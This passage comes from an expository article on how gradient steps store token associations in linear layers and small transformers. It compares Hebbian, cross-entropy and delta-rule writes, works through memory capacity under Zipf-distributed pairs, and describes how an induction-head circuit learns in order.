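With q = 0, no weight is ever negative, and Gritsenko and colleagues note that a network with a firing threshold of zero then ends up with every neuron active. A softmax doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on differences between scores. Gritsenko and colleagues also note that the rule with q = 0 changes only the weights between active neurons, whereas subtracting a nonzero q changes all of them. Similarly, for cross-entropy with one-hot outputs, the Hebbian update changes only the correct output's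 row of W, while the gradient changes all M rows.

A covariance rule multiplies two quantities' deviations from their means, so its average over the data is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. For token pairs, the rule would subtract the average output embedding in the data, Σ_y p(y) u_y, from each output embedding and the average input embedding, Σ_x p(x) e_x, from each input embedding. Each pair then has weight p(x,y) − p(x) p(y), which is the part of the cross-entropy weight that measures association. Subtracting only the output average gives the same total, so leaving the input uncentered, as the cross-entropy write does, changes nothing. The cross-entropy write differs from the covariance rule because it subtracts ū, which weights all M outputs equally instead of by frequency.

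Covariance weights can rank outputs differently from the first cross-entropy write. In the ten-pair example, the first cross-entropy write ranks the outputs after A correctly, as X, Y, Z. The covariance weights for X, Y and Z are 0.16, −0.10 and −0.06, which puts Z above Y although Z never followed A. Predicting the next token requires the overall frequencies as well as the associations.

A model could supply those frequencies through an output bias, a number it adds to each output's score regardless of the input. If the biases reproduced p(y) when W was zero, the residual would be p(y|x) − p(y), and the first write to W would be exactly the covariance matrix.

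### From counting pairs to correcting errors

On the first step from zero, the error takes no work to compute, because the vector to subtract is always ū. On later steps, the model has to compute all M scores and their softmax, and the write for an example is

η (u_y − û) e_x^T, where û = Σ_k p̂(k|x) u_k

The gradient step is one Hebbian update for the output that occurred, minus another for the outputs the model predicted. When the predictions for an input match its true probabilities, the two updates cancel on average, leaving no net change to the weights.

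The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced an error-correcting rule of this kind in 1960. Their delta rule is

ΔW = η (t − W k) k^T

where t is the target output. It is gradient descent on half the squared distance between t and W k. The actual output W k takes the place of the average predicted embedding û. From a zero start, W k is zero, so the delta rule's first update is η t k^T, which is purely Hebbian and has no centering.

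Widrow's Adaline, a device that sorts patterns into two classes, also uses error correction. In the version that Willshaw's thesis describes, it adjusts its weights by a fixed amount after a mistake and leaves them unchanged after a correct answer. If some setting of the weights separates the classes, the Adaline eventually finds one. A line of the associative net looks much like an Adaline, but its switches can only turn on, so it cannot undo a link that causes a wrong answer.

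The rules begin to differ when a pair is presented a second time. Suppose there are three outputs, X, Y and Z, all embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, W starts at zero, η = 0.5, and A→X is presented twice.

On the first presentation, the Hebbian update adds 0.5 to the score of X and leaves the others at 0. The cross-entropy gradient adds 0.333 to X and subtracts 0.167 from each of the others. The margin is 0.5 in both cases, so a softmax gives X a probability of 0.452 under either update.

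On the second presentation, the Hebbian update adds another 0.5, for a margin of 1. The gradient takes account of the probability that X already has. The residual is 1 − 0.452 = 0.548, so the write adds 0.274 to X and subtracts 0.137 from each of the others. The margin rises by 0.411, to 0.911. Continuing in the same way, and adding the delta rule with u_X as its target, gives these margins:

| Presentations of A→X | Hebbian update | Cross-entropy gradient | Delta rule |
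|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 4.97 | 1.00 |

The Hebbian update does not depend on W, so the hundredth presentation writes as much as the first and the margin grows steadily. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this update is gradient descent on the objective −v·(W k), which has no lower bound because scaling up W can always reduce it. The delta rule minimizes squared error, which reaches its minimum when W k equals t, so the updates stop there. Cross-entropy never reaches its minimum when an input has only one correct output, so the margin keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

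When an input has several possible outputs, unlimited growth gives wrong probabilities. Suppose X follows A two thirds of the time and Y follows it the rest of the time. The gradient on the full data vanishes once X's score exceeds Y's by log 2, or 0.69, because the probabilities are then correct. Under the Hebbian update, the gap keeps widening until the model assigns X nearly all the probability. Weight decay would stop the growth, but the pair weights would settle at values proportional to the pair frequencies, which generally don't produce the correct probabilities.

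With 50,257 outputs instead of three, the gradient's second write would be only about one part in 80,000 smaller than its first, so the two rules would take much longer to diverge.

### A trained layer as a sum over its training inputs

Because every step adds outer products, one can write the trained matrix as its starting value plus a sum over all the training examples it has seen. Let k_t be the layer's input at step t, and let ε_t be the error signal, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With one example per step, the matrix after T steps is

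W_T = W₀ + η Σ_t ε_t k_t^T

Applied to a new input q, it gives

W_T q = W₀ q + η Σ_t (k_t·q) ε_t

This is the dual form of the layer, which adds up the stored error signals, each multiplied by the dot product of its training input with the new input. The two expressions give the same output, but the dual form shows each example's contribution. In the ten-pair example, where one step with η = 1 averages over all ten examples, each of the four A→X examples adds 0.067 to the score of X after A. Each of the two A→Y examples subtracts 0.033, and the other four contribute nothing because their inputs are orthogonal to A. The total is the pair weight of 0.2.

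A Hebbian memory has the same form, but its stored values are known in advance. In a trained layer, ε_t depends on the weights at step t and therefore on all the earlier examples, so training on the same examples in a different order generally gives a different matrix.

Behrouz and colleagues treat the error signals as the content of the memory. They define an associative memory broadly, as any operator that maps keys to values, and show that one gradient step finds the matrix W that minimizes

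g·(W k) + |W − W_t|² / (2η)

where g = −ε is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The g·(W k) part favors an output that points against g, and the squared distance keeps W close to its current value W_t. The solution is W_t − η g k^T. They call g a local surprise signal and conclude that training a linear layer amounts to memorizing how surprising each example was. On this reading every gradient step is a Hebbian update, and only the stored values change as the model improves.

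With orthogonal inputs and a zero start, multiplying W by an input returns η times the sum of all the errors so far for that input, not just the latest one. Describing the layer as a map from inputs to their errors can therefore mislead, even though the algebra is exact. In the table, the tenth gradient write raises the margin by only 0.12, while the total is 2.50. For a pair the model has learned well, the latest error is close to zero and the accumulated sum produces the correct prediction. The choice of description hardly matters at the first step, because the error is just the label's embedding minus a constant vector.

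### How far the word "Hebbian" applies

The first write is Hebbian in form because it is a sum of outer products of input vectors and vectors representing the desired outputs, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. This description remains a reasonable approximation while the predictions are nearly uniform, but it fits later training poorly because the size of a write then depends on what the matrix already predicts. "Error-correcting" describes later training more accurately and is also true of the first step. If "Hebbian" is meant to imply a local rule, it does not apply even to the first step, except in the sense that the error is known in advance.

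None of this is evidence about how brains learn. The formula for the write follows from the chain rule and the choice of loss, so it would hold even if no neuron followed Hebb's rule. Kohonen likewise analyzed the mathematics of correlation matrices and set aside the question of their role in nervous systems. David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, reviewed in Willshaw's thesis, does make a claim about brains. It predicts that synapses from one type of fiber onto one type of cell strengthen when both are active. Physiologists can check that prediction in living tissue, but training a transformer cannot confirm or refute it.

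## Recall after one step with random embeddings

The first write gives a positive weight to every pair that occurs more often than a uniform guess would predict, but this does not guarantee a correct answer. In the ten-pair example, all three inputs had the right top answer after one step because their embeddings were orthogonal. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the stored pairs interfere with one another, and the rare pairs have the smallest weights.

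A matrix recovers a pair if it scores the pair's output above every other output for the pair's input, so that the margin is positive. For simplicity, we assume each input has one correct output. Pair i joins input i to output i and makes up a share p_i of the examples, with pair 1 the most frequent. With random embeddings, one gradient step recovers only the few most frequent pairs, although a matrix of the same size could store thousands.

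### How close random vectors are to orthogonal

Take two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Rotating both together doesn't change their dot product, so we can rotate them until the first points along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The dot product therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For d = 1024, the typical size is 1/32, or about 0.03.

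Larger overlaps are rare, but a large vocabulary has many pairs of tokens. In high dimension the overlap is nearly Gaussian, so at d = 1024 about one pair of vectors in 700 has an overlap larger than 0.1 in absolute value. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a given token has about 70 such neighbors, and its largest overlap is about 0.13. Over all 1.25 billion pairs of tokens, the largest overlap is about 0.2.

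This maximum grows very slowly with vocabulary size, rising by only about 3% when the vocabulary doubles to 100,000 tokens. The proofs in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* rely on a general bound of this kind. If the number of tokens is at most some fixed power of d, then with high probability no overlap exceeds a constant times √(log d / d). A 1,024-dimensional space can therefore hold 50,000 vectors whose overlaps all stay near or below 0.2, even though at most 1,024 vectors can be exactly orthogonal.

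### Two overlapping inputs

An overlap does the most harm when one pair is much more frequent than the other. The smallest case has two inputs with overlap r and two outputs with orthogonal embeddings, all of length 1. From a zero start, the model gives each output a probability of 1/2, so the first write is

W₁ = (η/2) [p_1 (u_1 − u_2) e_1^T + p_2 (u_2 − u_1) e_2^T]

The two pairs write in opposite output directions. Multiplying W₁ by e_1 returns the whole contribution of pair 1 and r times the contribution of pair 2, which has the wrong sign for input 1. The margins after the step are

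m_1 = η (p_1 − r p_2)

m_2 = η (p_2 − r p_1)

The rarer pair therefore moves the wrong way whenever r p_1 is greater than p_2. With p_1 = 0.75, p_2 = 0.25 and η = 1, the margins are:

| Overlap r | Margin of the frequent pair | Margin of the rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

At r = 0.8, the frequent pair lowers the rare pair's margin by 0.6, while the rare pair raises it by only 0.25. The step therefore reduces the probability of the correct output for input 2 from 0.5 to 0.41. When the overlap is negative, each pair raises the other's margin, because with only two outputs, a push away from output 1 is a push toward output 2.

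The failure requires unequal frequencies. If each pair makes up half of the data, each margin is η(1 − r)/2, which is positive for any overlap r below 1. At r = 0.8 and η = 1, both margins are 0.1, so the model gets both inputs right after the step, though narrowly.

The average loss can hide the damage. In the example with r = 0.8 and η = 1, it falls from 0.69 to 0.56, because three quarters of the examples improve. A larger step exposes the problem. At η = 10 the margins are 5.5 and −3.5, and the loss rises to 0.89, nearly all of it from the rare pair. In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes and colleagues prove that the loss after one step from zero is at least

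η (r p_1 − p_2) p_2

whenever r p_1 exceeds p_2. Since this bound grows in proportion to η, a large enough learning rate can make the loss spike to any height. They describe the frequent token as erasing the rare one, although further training eventually makes both margins positive.

An overlap of 0.8 is far larger than random vectors in 1,024 dimensions would produce, though it can occur in very low dimension or between trained embeddings of similar words. But a smaller overlap r can also cause failure if pair 1 is more than 1/r times as frequent as pair 2. For a typical random overlap of 1/32, pair 1 must be more than 32 times as frequent. Under Zipf's law with a = 1.5, the most common pair is about 32 times as frequent as the tenth and a million times as frequent as the ten-thousandth.

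### Signal and interference with many pairs

For many pairs with random embeddings, the centering term is negligible, since the output embeddings average to almost zero. The first write is then close to η Σ_k p_k u_k e_k^T, and the score of output j for input i is

η Σ_k p_k (u_j·u_k)(e_k·e_i)

Each stored pair k contributes a term to this score, scaled by two overlaps, one between output embeddings and one between input embeddings. For the correct output, j = i, both overlaps equal 1 in the k = i term, so that term contributes the signal, η p_i. All other terms are interference, and the size of each depends on how many of its two overlaps are small.

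Take the tenth pair at d = 1024 and a = 1.5, and compare its signal with the score of output 1, its most dangerous rival. In units of η p_1, the typical sizes are:

| Stored pair | Output whose score it changes | Typical size | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 10 | output 10 (signal) | p_10 | 0.032 |
| Pair 1 | output 1 | p_1/√d | 0.031 |
| Pair 10 | output 1 | p_10/√d | 0.001 |
| Pair 2 | output 1 | p_2/d | 0.0003 |

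Pair 1 causes nearly all the interference with input 10. It writes output 1 at full strength, so only the small overlap between inputs 1 and 10 limits its effect. Pair 2's contribution to the score of output 1 is scaled by two small overlaps, one between inputs and one between outputs, and is about a hundred times smaller than pair 1's. Pair 2 interferes more by raising the score of output 2, where its typical contribution is p_2/√d, or 0.011.

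The learning rate scales signal and interference equally, so a larger single step cannot change which output ranks first. Reducing the number of pairs also helps little, because the interference comes mainly from the few most frequent pairs, which remain even if the data contains a thousand pairs instead of a hundred thousand.

### How many pairs one step recovers

A pair is safe if its signal p_i is clearly larger than p_1/√d. Under Zipf's law, p_i/p_1 = i^(−a), so the two are equal when

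i^(−a) = 1/√d, or i = d^(1/(2a))

For d = 1024 and a = 1.5, this is the cube root of 1024, or about 10. Other values are just as modest:

| Dimensions d | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 16,384 | 57 | 25 | 11 |

At a = 1.5, doubling the number of recovered pairs requires eight times as many dimensions, and so 64 times as many entries in W. A steeper distribution increases both factors, because the later pairs are weaker relative to the first.

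*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* proves this estimate for a > 1, Gaussian embeddings and a vocabulary size at least of order d (Theorem 4.3). With high probability, one step on the full data distribution recovers d^(1/(2a)) pairs, up to factors of log d.

The lower bound in the proof follows from the comparison above. No overlap exceeds about √(log d / d), so every pair whose frequency is clearly above that level outscores its rivals. The upper bound requires showing that not many rarer pairs are recalled by chance. A rare pair can beat output 1 if its input has a negative overlap with input 1, which occurs half the time. But it must also beat outputs 2, 3 and so on, and its input's overlaps with their inputs are independent. Beating the most frequent log d or so outputs at once is so unlikely that, with high probability, no pair far beyond the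 threshold does it.

For finite d, the cutoff is gradual. If the overlaps are treated as independent Gaussian numbers, with d = 1024 and a = 1.5, the tenth pair's output has about an 84% chance of scoring higher than all the more frequent outputs. The chance is about one half for the twentieth pair and no more than about 1% for the hundredth. Adding up these chances for all pairs, and allowing for the weaker interference on all the other outputs, gives about twenty recovered pairs. The formula d^(1/(2a)) therefore predicts how the number of recovered pairs grows with d better than it predicts the exact count.

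Simulations in the same paper confirm the growth rate. Each run took one gradient step on the full distribution of 100,000 pairs and counted the pairs recovered. The runs covered several Zipf exponents and embedding dimensions, and each was repeated 16 times. The exponents fitted to the average counts agreed with 1/(2a). From the same starting gradient, one step of the optimizer Muon recovers about d^(1+1/(2a)) pairs. Further steps of ordinary gradient descent also recover more pairs than the first step alone.

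Increasing the batch size for the first step soon stops helping. A batch of B examples contains most pairs with a frequency above 1/B. Under Zipf's law, these are about the B^(1/a) most frequent pairs. By Theorem 4.3, the number of recovered pairs is the smaller of B^(1/a) and d^(1/(2a)), again up to logarithmic factors. The two are equal at B = √d, which is 32 examples when d = 1024. A larger batch includes more rare pairs and makes their weights more accurate, but those weights are still too small compared with the interference from frequent pairs. In a simulation with a = 1.5, the number of pairs that gradient descent recovered also leveled off at a small batch size.

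### The error that remains

The matrix can answer most examples correctly after recovering only ten of the 100,000 pairs, because those ten are the most common. With a = 1.5, they make up 77% of the examples. If the matrix recovers exactly these pairs, its error (the share of examples with a wrong top answer) is 23%.

The general error law follows from the same threshold. If the matrix recovers the first k pairs, the error is the combined frequency of the rest, which is roughly proportional to

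Σ_{i>k} i^(−a) ≈ k^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1)

Inserting k = d^(1/(2a)) gives

error ∝ d^(−(a−1)/(2a))

In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes and colleagues prove this law, up to logarithmic factors, for a matrix whose pair weights equal the frequencies. For a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many dimensions. Theorem 4.3's lower bound on the cross-entropy loss has the same exponent and holds for every learning rate. Each pair the matrix fails to recover has a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so it adds at least p_i log 2 to the loss.

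The setting of Cabannes and colleagues differs only in that many inputs can share an output. This does not affect the law for frequency weights. Their criterion compares d times an input's squared weight with the largest sum of squared weights over the inputs of any one output. Squared frequencies fall off so steeply that the first pair dominates this sum. Even if every input had the same output, the first pair would account for 83% of the sum at a = 1.5. The criterion therefore still compares p_i with roughly p_1/√d.

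Their analysis also covers other weights, including powers of the frequency. If the weight is p_i^ρ, the signal falls off as i^(−ρa), and the threshold moves out to d^(1/(2ρa)). Taking the square root of every weight (ρ = 1/2) thus raises the threshold at d = 1024 and a = 1.5 from 10 pairs to about 100. One can also give equal weight to roughly the d most frequent pairs and leave out the rest. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the results are:

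| Pair weights | Pairs recovered | Error | Increase in d that halves the error at a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency p_i | d^(1/(2a)) | d^(−(a−1)/(2a)) | 64 times |
| Square root of p_i | d^(1/a) | d^(−(a−1)/a) | 8 times |
| 1 for the top d or so, 0 for the rest | d | d^(−(a−1)) | 4 times |

The improvement from smaller powers has a limit. When 2ρa drops below 1, the many rare pairs together cause more interference than the frequent ones, and the dimension needed for a given error starts to grow with the number of pairs.

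Cabannes and colleagues checked the laws with 100 inputs, five outputs and a = 2, averaging over 100 runs. With frequency weights, the error fell as d^(−1/4), as predicted. With equal weights for only the d/8 most frequent inputs, it fell as 1/d. With equal weights for all 100 inputs, the error was high while d was below 100 and fell rapidly once d was above 100.

Using a limited number of examples adds a separate error, because the matrix cannot recover pairs missing from those examples. About T^(1/a) different inputs appear in T examples, and the missing ones add an error proportional to T^(−(1−1/a)). With frequency weights, this error falls to the level of the interference error at T = √d, where a larger batch stops helping.

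Ordinary text is harder than any of these examples because its exponent is close to 1, which makes the formula's exponent (a − 1)/(2a) close to zero. Theorem 4.3 does not apply at a = 1, but comparing p_i with p_1/√d still gives a rough threshold at the √d most frequent tokens. At d = 1024 that is 32 tokens, which make up about 36% of the text if the vocabulary has 50,257. The error would then fall only linearly in log d.

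### Equal weights

If the matrix is still a sum of outer products of the same random embeddings, but every pair has weight 1, the signal is 1 for every pair. For any other pair's input, the most frequent pair then adds only about 0.03 to the score of its own output at d = 1024, which is too little to outweigh the signal.

The combined interference from all the other pairs limits recall in an equal-weight matrix. If all outputs are distinct, each other pair adds about 1/d to the score of a given wrong output, because its contribution is the product of two small overlaps. These contributions have random signs, so n of them add up to about √n/d rather than n/d. With 10,000 pairs and 1,024 dimensions, the interference is about 0.1. It matches the signal only when n is about d², or roughly a million.

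Full recovery sets in somewhat earlier, because the correct output must beat every rival and not just a typical one. The largest of n Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which brings in a factor of log n. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* first proved that the equal-weight sum recovers all n pairs when d² exceeds n times a power of log n. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, reduced the requirement to

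d² > 8 n log n

as n and d grow. At d = 1024 this formula gives about 14,000 pairs, more than ten times the number of dimensions. With one-hot embeddings, the same matrix could hold at most 1,024. Accepting a little interference among near-orthogonal vectors therefore increases the capacity greatly, provided the weights are similar.

Barnfield and colleagues also show that, with high probability, some matrix recovers all n pairs if d² is above 2 n log n by a fixed proportion, and none does if d² is below it by a fixed proportion. For d = 1024, the formula gives a limit of about 49,000 pairs, so equal weights reach more than a quarter of the limit. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same two constants by a different method, from statistical physics. These limits are for very large matrices. In their experiments, trained matrices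 of moderate size stored more pairs than the formula predicts.

The factor of four between the equal-weight sum and the best matrix comes from variation in the correct scores. Under equal weights, the correct score averages 1 but varies from pair to pair as much as the wrong scores do. A few pairs have both a low correct score and a high wrong score, and full recovery requires every pair to succeed. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the best matrix keeps nearly all correct scores close together, just above the highest score a wrong output is likely to reach.

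Barnfield and colleagues construct a near-optimal matrix similarly. They store all pairs with equal weights in most of the dimensions and reserve a small block of dimensions for corrections. In that block, they add outer products only for pairs whose margins are too small, with larger weights for pairs that fall further short. The extra weight depends on a pair's margin, not on its frequency.

Equal weights have a drawback when the data contains far more pairs than the matrix can hold. With 100,000 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, the interference is about 0.3, and the strongest of 100,000 rivals typically scores about 1.4. A Gaussian estimate suggests that the correct answer still scores highest for about one pair in eight, or over 12,000 pairs. Because equal weights do not favor common pairs, on average only about an eighth of the examples would get the right answer. Frequency weights recover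 only about twenty pairs, but those pairs account for more than three quarters of the examples. When memory is too small for the data, the first write thus favors the pairs that matter most for the average loss, but it favors them too strongly. Intermediate weights, such as the square root of the frequency, would recover more pairs and leave a smaller error.

### When outputs are shared

The matrix can store on the order of d² pairs only if their outputs are distinct, as when countries are paired with their capitals. When many inputs share an output, as when countries are paired with their continents, the matrix can store only about d equally weighted pairs.

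The variance of the margin explains the drop. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* calculates how much every other stored pair adds to the variance of the margin between a correct output and one particular rival. A pair with an unrelated output adds about 2/d². A pair whose output is that rival adds about 1/d, because it affects the rival's score directly and is scaled down only by the overlap between the inputs. At d = 1024, a pair that stores the rival adds 512 times as much variance as an unrelated pair.

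With distinct outputs, only one pair has the rival as its output, so the total variance from n pairs is about 2n/d². With M equally common outputs, about n/M pairs have the rival as their output, and these pairs alone add n/(Md) to the variance. The interference stays small only if n is well below Md, so for fixed M the capacity grows in proportion to d instead of d².

Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. With M outputs, the learned part of W has rank at most M − 1, so it uses at most M − 1 independent output directions, each with d adjustable numbers. With five outputs and d = 1,024, that is about 4,000 adjustable numbers in a matrix with over a million entries.

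Cabannes and colleagues prove a matching limit for fixed weights. If the most common output keeps a fixed share of the data, then for any choice of weights there is an assignment of outputs to inputs for which the error is at least of the order of d^(−(a−1)), which is the error left after recovering the d most frequent pairs. Their limit of about d pairs is consistent with the limit of about d² in the later papers because the two describe different kinds of data. Next-token prediction has elements of both because some tokens follow only a few inputs, while a token such as "the" follows thousands.

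### Frequency and the outer-product form

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* obtains equal weights from one gradient step on the correlation loss, which is minus the sum of the correct scores, with each pair counted once. If all pairs are equally frequent, the first cross-entropy write is almost the same matrix, up to a constant factor.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs with distinct outputs and random embeddings in 1,024 dimensions. One gradient step will almost certainly recover all 10,000 if every pair is equally common, but it recovers only about twenty if their frequencies follow Zipf's law with a = 1.5. The loss, embeddings and outer products are the same in both cases, so the first write stores rare pairs poorly because it weights pairs by frequency, not because it sums outer products.

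## Inputs that mix several embeddings in a small transformer

So far, every input to the matrix has been a single embedding, but inside a transformer the input is usually a sum. A token enters as its embedding plus a vector for its position, and an attention layer passes on a weighted average of the vectors at many positions. One part of the sum may predict the next token while hundreds of others don't. With enough data, the first gradient step writes the parts that vary with the output into the matrix, and the unrelated parts cancel.

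### The write for a general input vector

Let h be the input vector, whatever it consists of. The chain rule works as before with h in place of e_x, so the gradient for an example with output y is

Σ_k (p̂(k|h) − 1[k = y]) u_k h^T

Now average over the data and collect the terms for each output k. The indicator keeps only the examples in which k occurred, so its part averages to p(k), the share of examples with output k, times the mean input in those examples. With E for the average over the data, define

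μ_k = E[h | y = k]

μ̂_k = E[p̂(k|h) h] / p(k)

One gradient step then adds

η Σ_k p(k) u_k (μ_k − μ̂_k)^T

This is Lemma 2 of Bietti and colleagues. The vector μ_k is the mean of the inputs that came before output k, and μ̂_k is the mean of all inputs, weighted by the probability the model currently gives to k. The step moves W toward pairing u_k with μ_k − μ̂_k.

If W starts at zero, every prediction is 1/M. The coefficient of u_k in the write is then η times

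p(k) (μ_k − h̄) + (p(k) − 1/M) h̄

where h̄ is the mean input over all the data. The second term vanishes if all outputs are equally common. Otherwise it stores each output's overall frequency, as in the single-token case. The first term depends only on means, so a component of h that has the same average before every output contributes nothing to it, however large that component is in individual examples.

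### How averaging cancels the position

Bietti and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a model that has to name the token in its input and ignore the position:

h = e_y + pos_t

Here pos_t is the vector for position t. The N tokens are equally common, and t is equally likely to be any of T positions, whatever the token. Each single example writes its position into the matrix along with its token. But every output occurs equally often at every position, so

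μ_k = e_k + m and h̄ = ē + m

where m is the mean position vector and ē the mean token embedding. Subtracting removes m, which leaves

W₁ = (η/N) Σ_k u_k (e_k − ē)^T

If all the vectors are orthogonal and of unit length, the correct output has a margin of η/N at every position after one step, so the model is a perfect classifier that ignores position.

The step is highly idealized, as Bietti and colleagues say. It uses the population gradient, which is the average over the entire data distribution. In a finite sample, an output that occurs once is stored with its position as strongly as with its token. When an output has 100 examples spread over 256 positions, the leftover weight of any one position is typically only 0.006 times the token's.

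The dimension must also be large enough to keep position vectors nearly orthogonal to token embeddings. For 65 tokens and 128 dimensions, a rough Gaussian estimate puts the strongest wrong score at about 0.4 times the correct one, which leaves a comfortable margin.

Bietti and colleagues also assume that the number of positions, T, is large. m cancels above for any T, but a large T helps when the cancellation is incomplete, for instance because some outputs are more common than others. When T is 256, m has a length of only 0.06, so little of it can remain.

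### When the position predicts the output

The cancellation fails if position and output are correlated. Take two equally common tokens, A and B, and two positions. Suppose A is at position 1 in 90% of its examples and B is at position 2 in 90% of its examples. After one step with η = 1, the matrix pairs u_A with

0.25 (e_A − e_B) + 0.2 (pos_1 − pos_2)

and u_B with the negative of this vector. The margin for A is 0.9 at position 1 but only 0.1 at position 2. Without the correlation, it would be 0.5 at both.

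The token alone determines the answer here, so the position adds no information. The write still gives position 80% of the token's weight, because the first step measures how each component varies with the output separately and does not correct for two components carrying the same information. With two irrelevant components like this, an A with unusual values for both would score below B.

### The two-layer model and its probes

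Bietti and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic text, generated character by character from Shakespeare's bigram frequencies with a vocabulary of 65 characters. Each sequence has a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same output character always follows a given trigger, but the pairing changes between sequences. To predict the character after a repeated trigger, the model must look up what followed that trigger earlier. A two-layer attention circuit called an induction head can do this.

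The model has 128 dimensions and trains on sequences of 256 characters. The embeddings, the value matrices, and the first layer's attention output matrix stay frozen at their random initial values. The four trained matrices are the key-query matrix in each of the two attention layers, the second layer's attention output matrix, and a linear feed-forward matrix. A key-query matrix W_K gives position t the score h_t·(W_K h_T), where h_T is the vector at the position from which the model makes its prediction. A softmax converts these scores into attention weights.

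Because the embeddings are frozen, the researchers could work out which pairs each matrix should store and check for them. They applied the matrix to the input of each target pair and measured memory recall as the fraction of pairs for which the intended partner scored highest. The attention output matrix has 65 target pairs, each linking a character's embedding, transformed by the value matrix, to the same character's output embedding.

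The probe doesn't measure the size of the scores. Dividing the matrix by a thousand would leave recall unchanged but make the predictions almost uniform. For the feed-forward matrix, where many characters can follow each input, the researchers instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the matrix's own predictions were from the true bigram probabilities. This divergence is zero when two distributions match.

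### The attention output matrix learns first

To find the order in which the matrices learn, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix and trained only on the characters that follow repeated triggers. They then froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. While the attention output matrix was frozen, the probes showed no learning in the key-query matrices. When they trained only the attention output matrix, it learned the correct pairs, but the model's accuracy remained poor.

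Lemma 2 explains both parts of the second result. With random key-query matrices, attention is nearly uniform, so the input to the attention output matrix is an average over the whole sequence. The correct character is always in that average because it followed the trigger earlier. Other characters appear no more often than usual, so their contributions cancel over many sequences. In a simplified task with one trigger and uniformly distributed characters, the remaining pair weight is η/(NT), or η/16,640 for 65 characters and 256 positions.

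This weight is enough for high recall but not for good predictions. In any one sequence, each character in the average raises its own output's score, so the correct character barely stands out.

The write also stores some pairs that the task doesn't need. The first attention layer averages too, so transformed copies of the correct character appear at later positions, and the attention output matrix also links these copies to the output. If the character first appears halfway through the sequence, this unwanted link is about 0.69 times as strong as the intended one. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the unwanted link may disappear once attention focuses on the right positions.

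They also estimated the one-step classifier from finite data and found a usable signal after tens of thousands of characters, with better results in higher dimensions. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyze this sampling problem for sequences of length L in which one token determines the label. They split the first write into the desired pairs, random noise and a bias. The bias is the term (p(k) − 1/M) h̄ from above. It appears even when all labels are equally likely, because their counts in a finite sample differ.

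For orthogonal embeddings, the noise in one pair weight is about √(L/n) times the signal after n sequences of length L. About 4,000 sequences of length 256 therefore reduce the noise to a quarter of the signal. With random embeddings, more data can partly replace a larger matrix. In experiments where Vural and colleagues increased sequence length in proportion to vocabulary size V, the required d² grew as V^2.02 when n was proportional to V log V, but only as V^1.42 when n was proportional to V^1.5.

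### How the key-query matrices follow

The gradient of a key-query matrix shows why it has to wait. Start W_K at zero, so that all positions receive equal attention. One step then adds

η E[(1/T) Σ_t g_t (h_t − h̃) h_T^T]

where h̃ is the mean vector in the sequence and

g_t = Σ_k (1[k = y] − p̂(k)) u_k·(W_O V h_t)

W_O is the attention output matrix and V is the value matrix. The number g_t measures how much extra attention to position t would improve the prediction. The write is again a sum of outer products, but each is weighted by g_t as well as by how often its vectors occur together.

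If W_O is zero, every g_t is zero and W_K doesn't change. If W_O is random, g_t is unrelated to the correct answer. Once W_O holds the right pairs, g_t is largest at positions that contain the correct character, and the gradient step increases attention to them.

Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can build the whole circuit, with one step each on the attention output matrix, the second key-query matrix and the first key-query matrix, in that order. The proof uses population gradients and feeds only selected parts of each sum to the key-query matrices, so it doesn't describe joint training. The freezing experiments support the order, because the second key-query matrix was easier to learn with the first frozen than the first was with the second frozen, although training both together seemed to help.

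In a follow-up, *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) use the same three steps to study how the first key-query matrix learns to attend to the previous token. When each absolute position has its own vector, the score linking position t to position t − 1 is proportional to 1/t and to the probability that the first trigger is at t − 1. The factor 1/t alone makes the link at position 200 twenty times weaker than at position 10. In a model that Wang and Sato trained on sequences of length 256, most links beyond position 128 failed the recall probe.

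Relative position vectors, which represent the distance back from the current token, avoid this weakness. Every position contributes to the same "one step back" vector, and the trained matrix stored over 90% of its target pairs. However, the matrix links that vector to particular token embeddings, so the circuit does not activate for tokens absent from training.

Key-query matrices can also store misleading links between positions. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on sequences with ℓ irrelevant tokens before a trigger, an output token right after it, and another ℓ irrelevant tokens before the trigger repeats. When ℓ is always 3, the model predicts from position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. One gradient step on the key-query matrix writes a link from position 9 to position 5 with the same weight as the useful link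 from the trigger to the token that followed it. In test sequences where the two gaps differ in length, the position link points to the wrong token.

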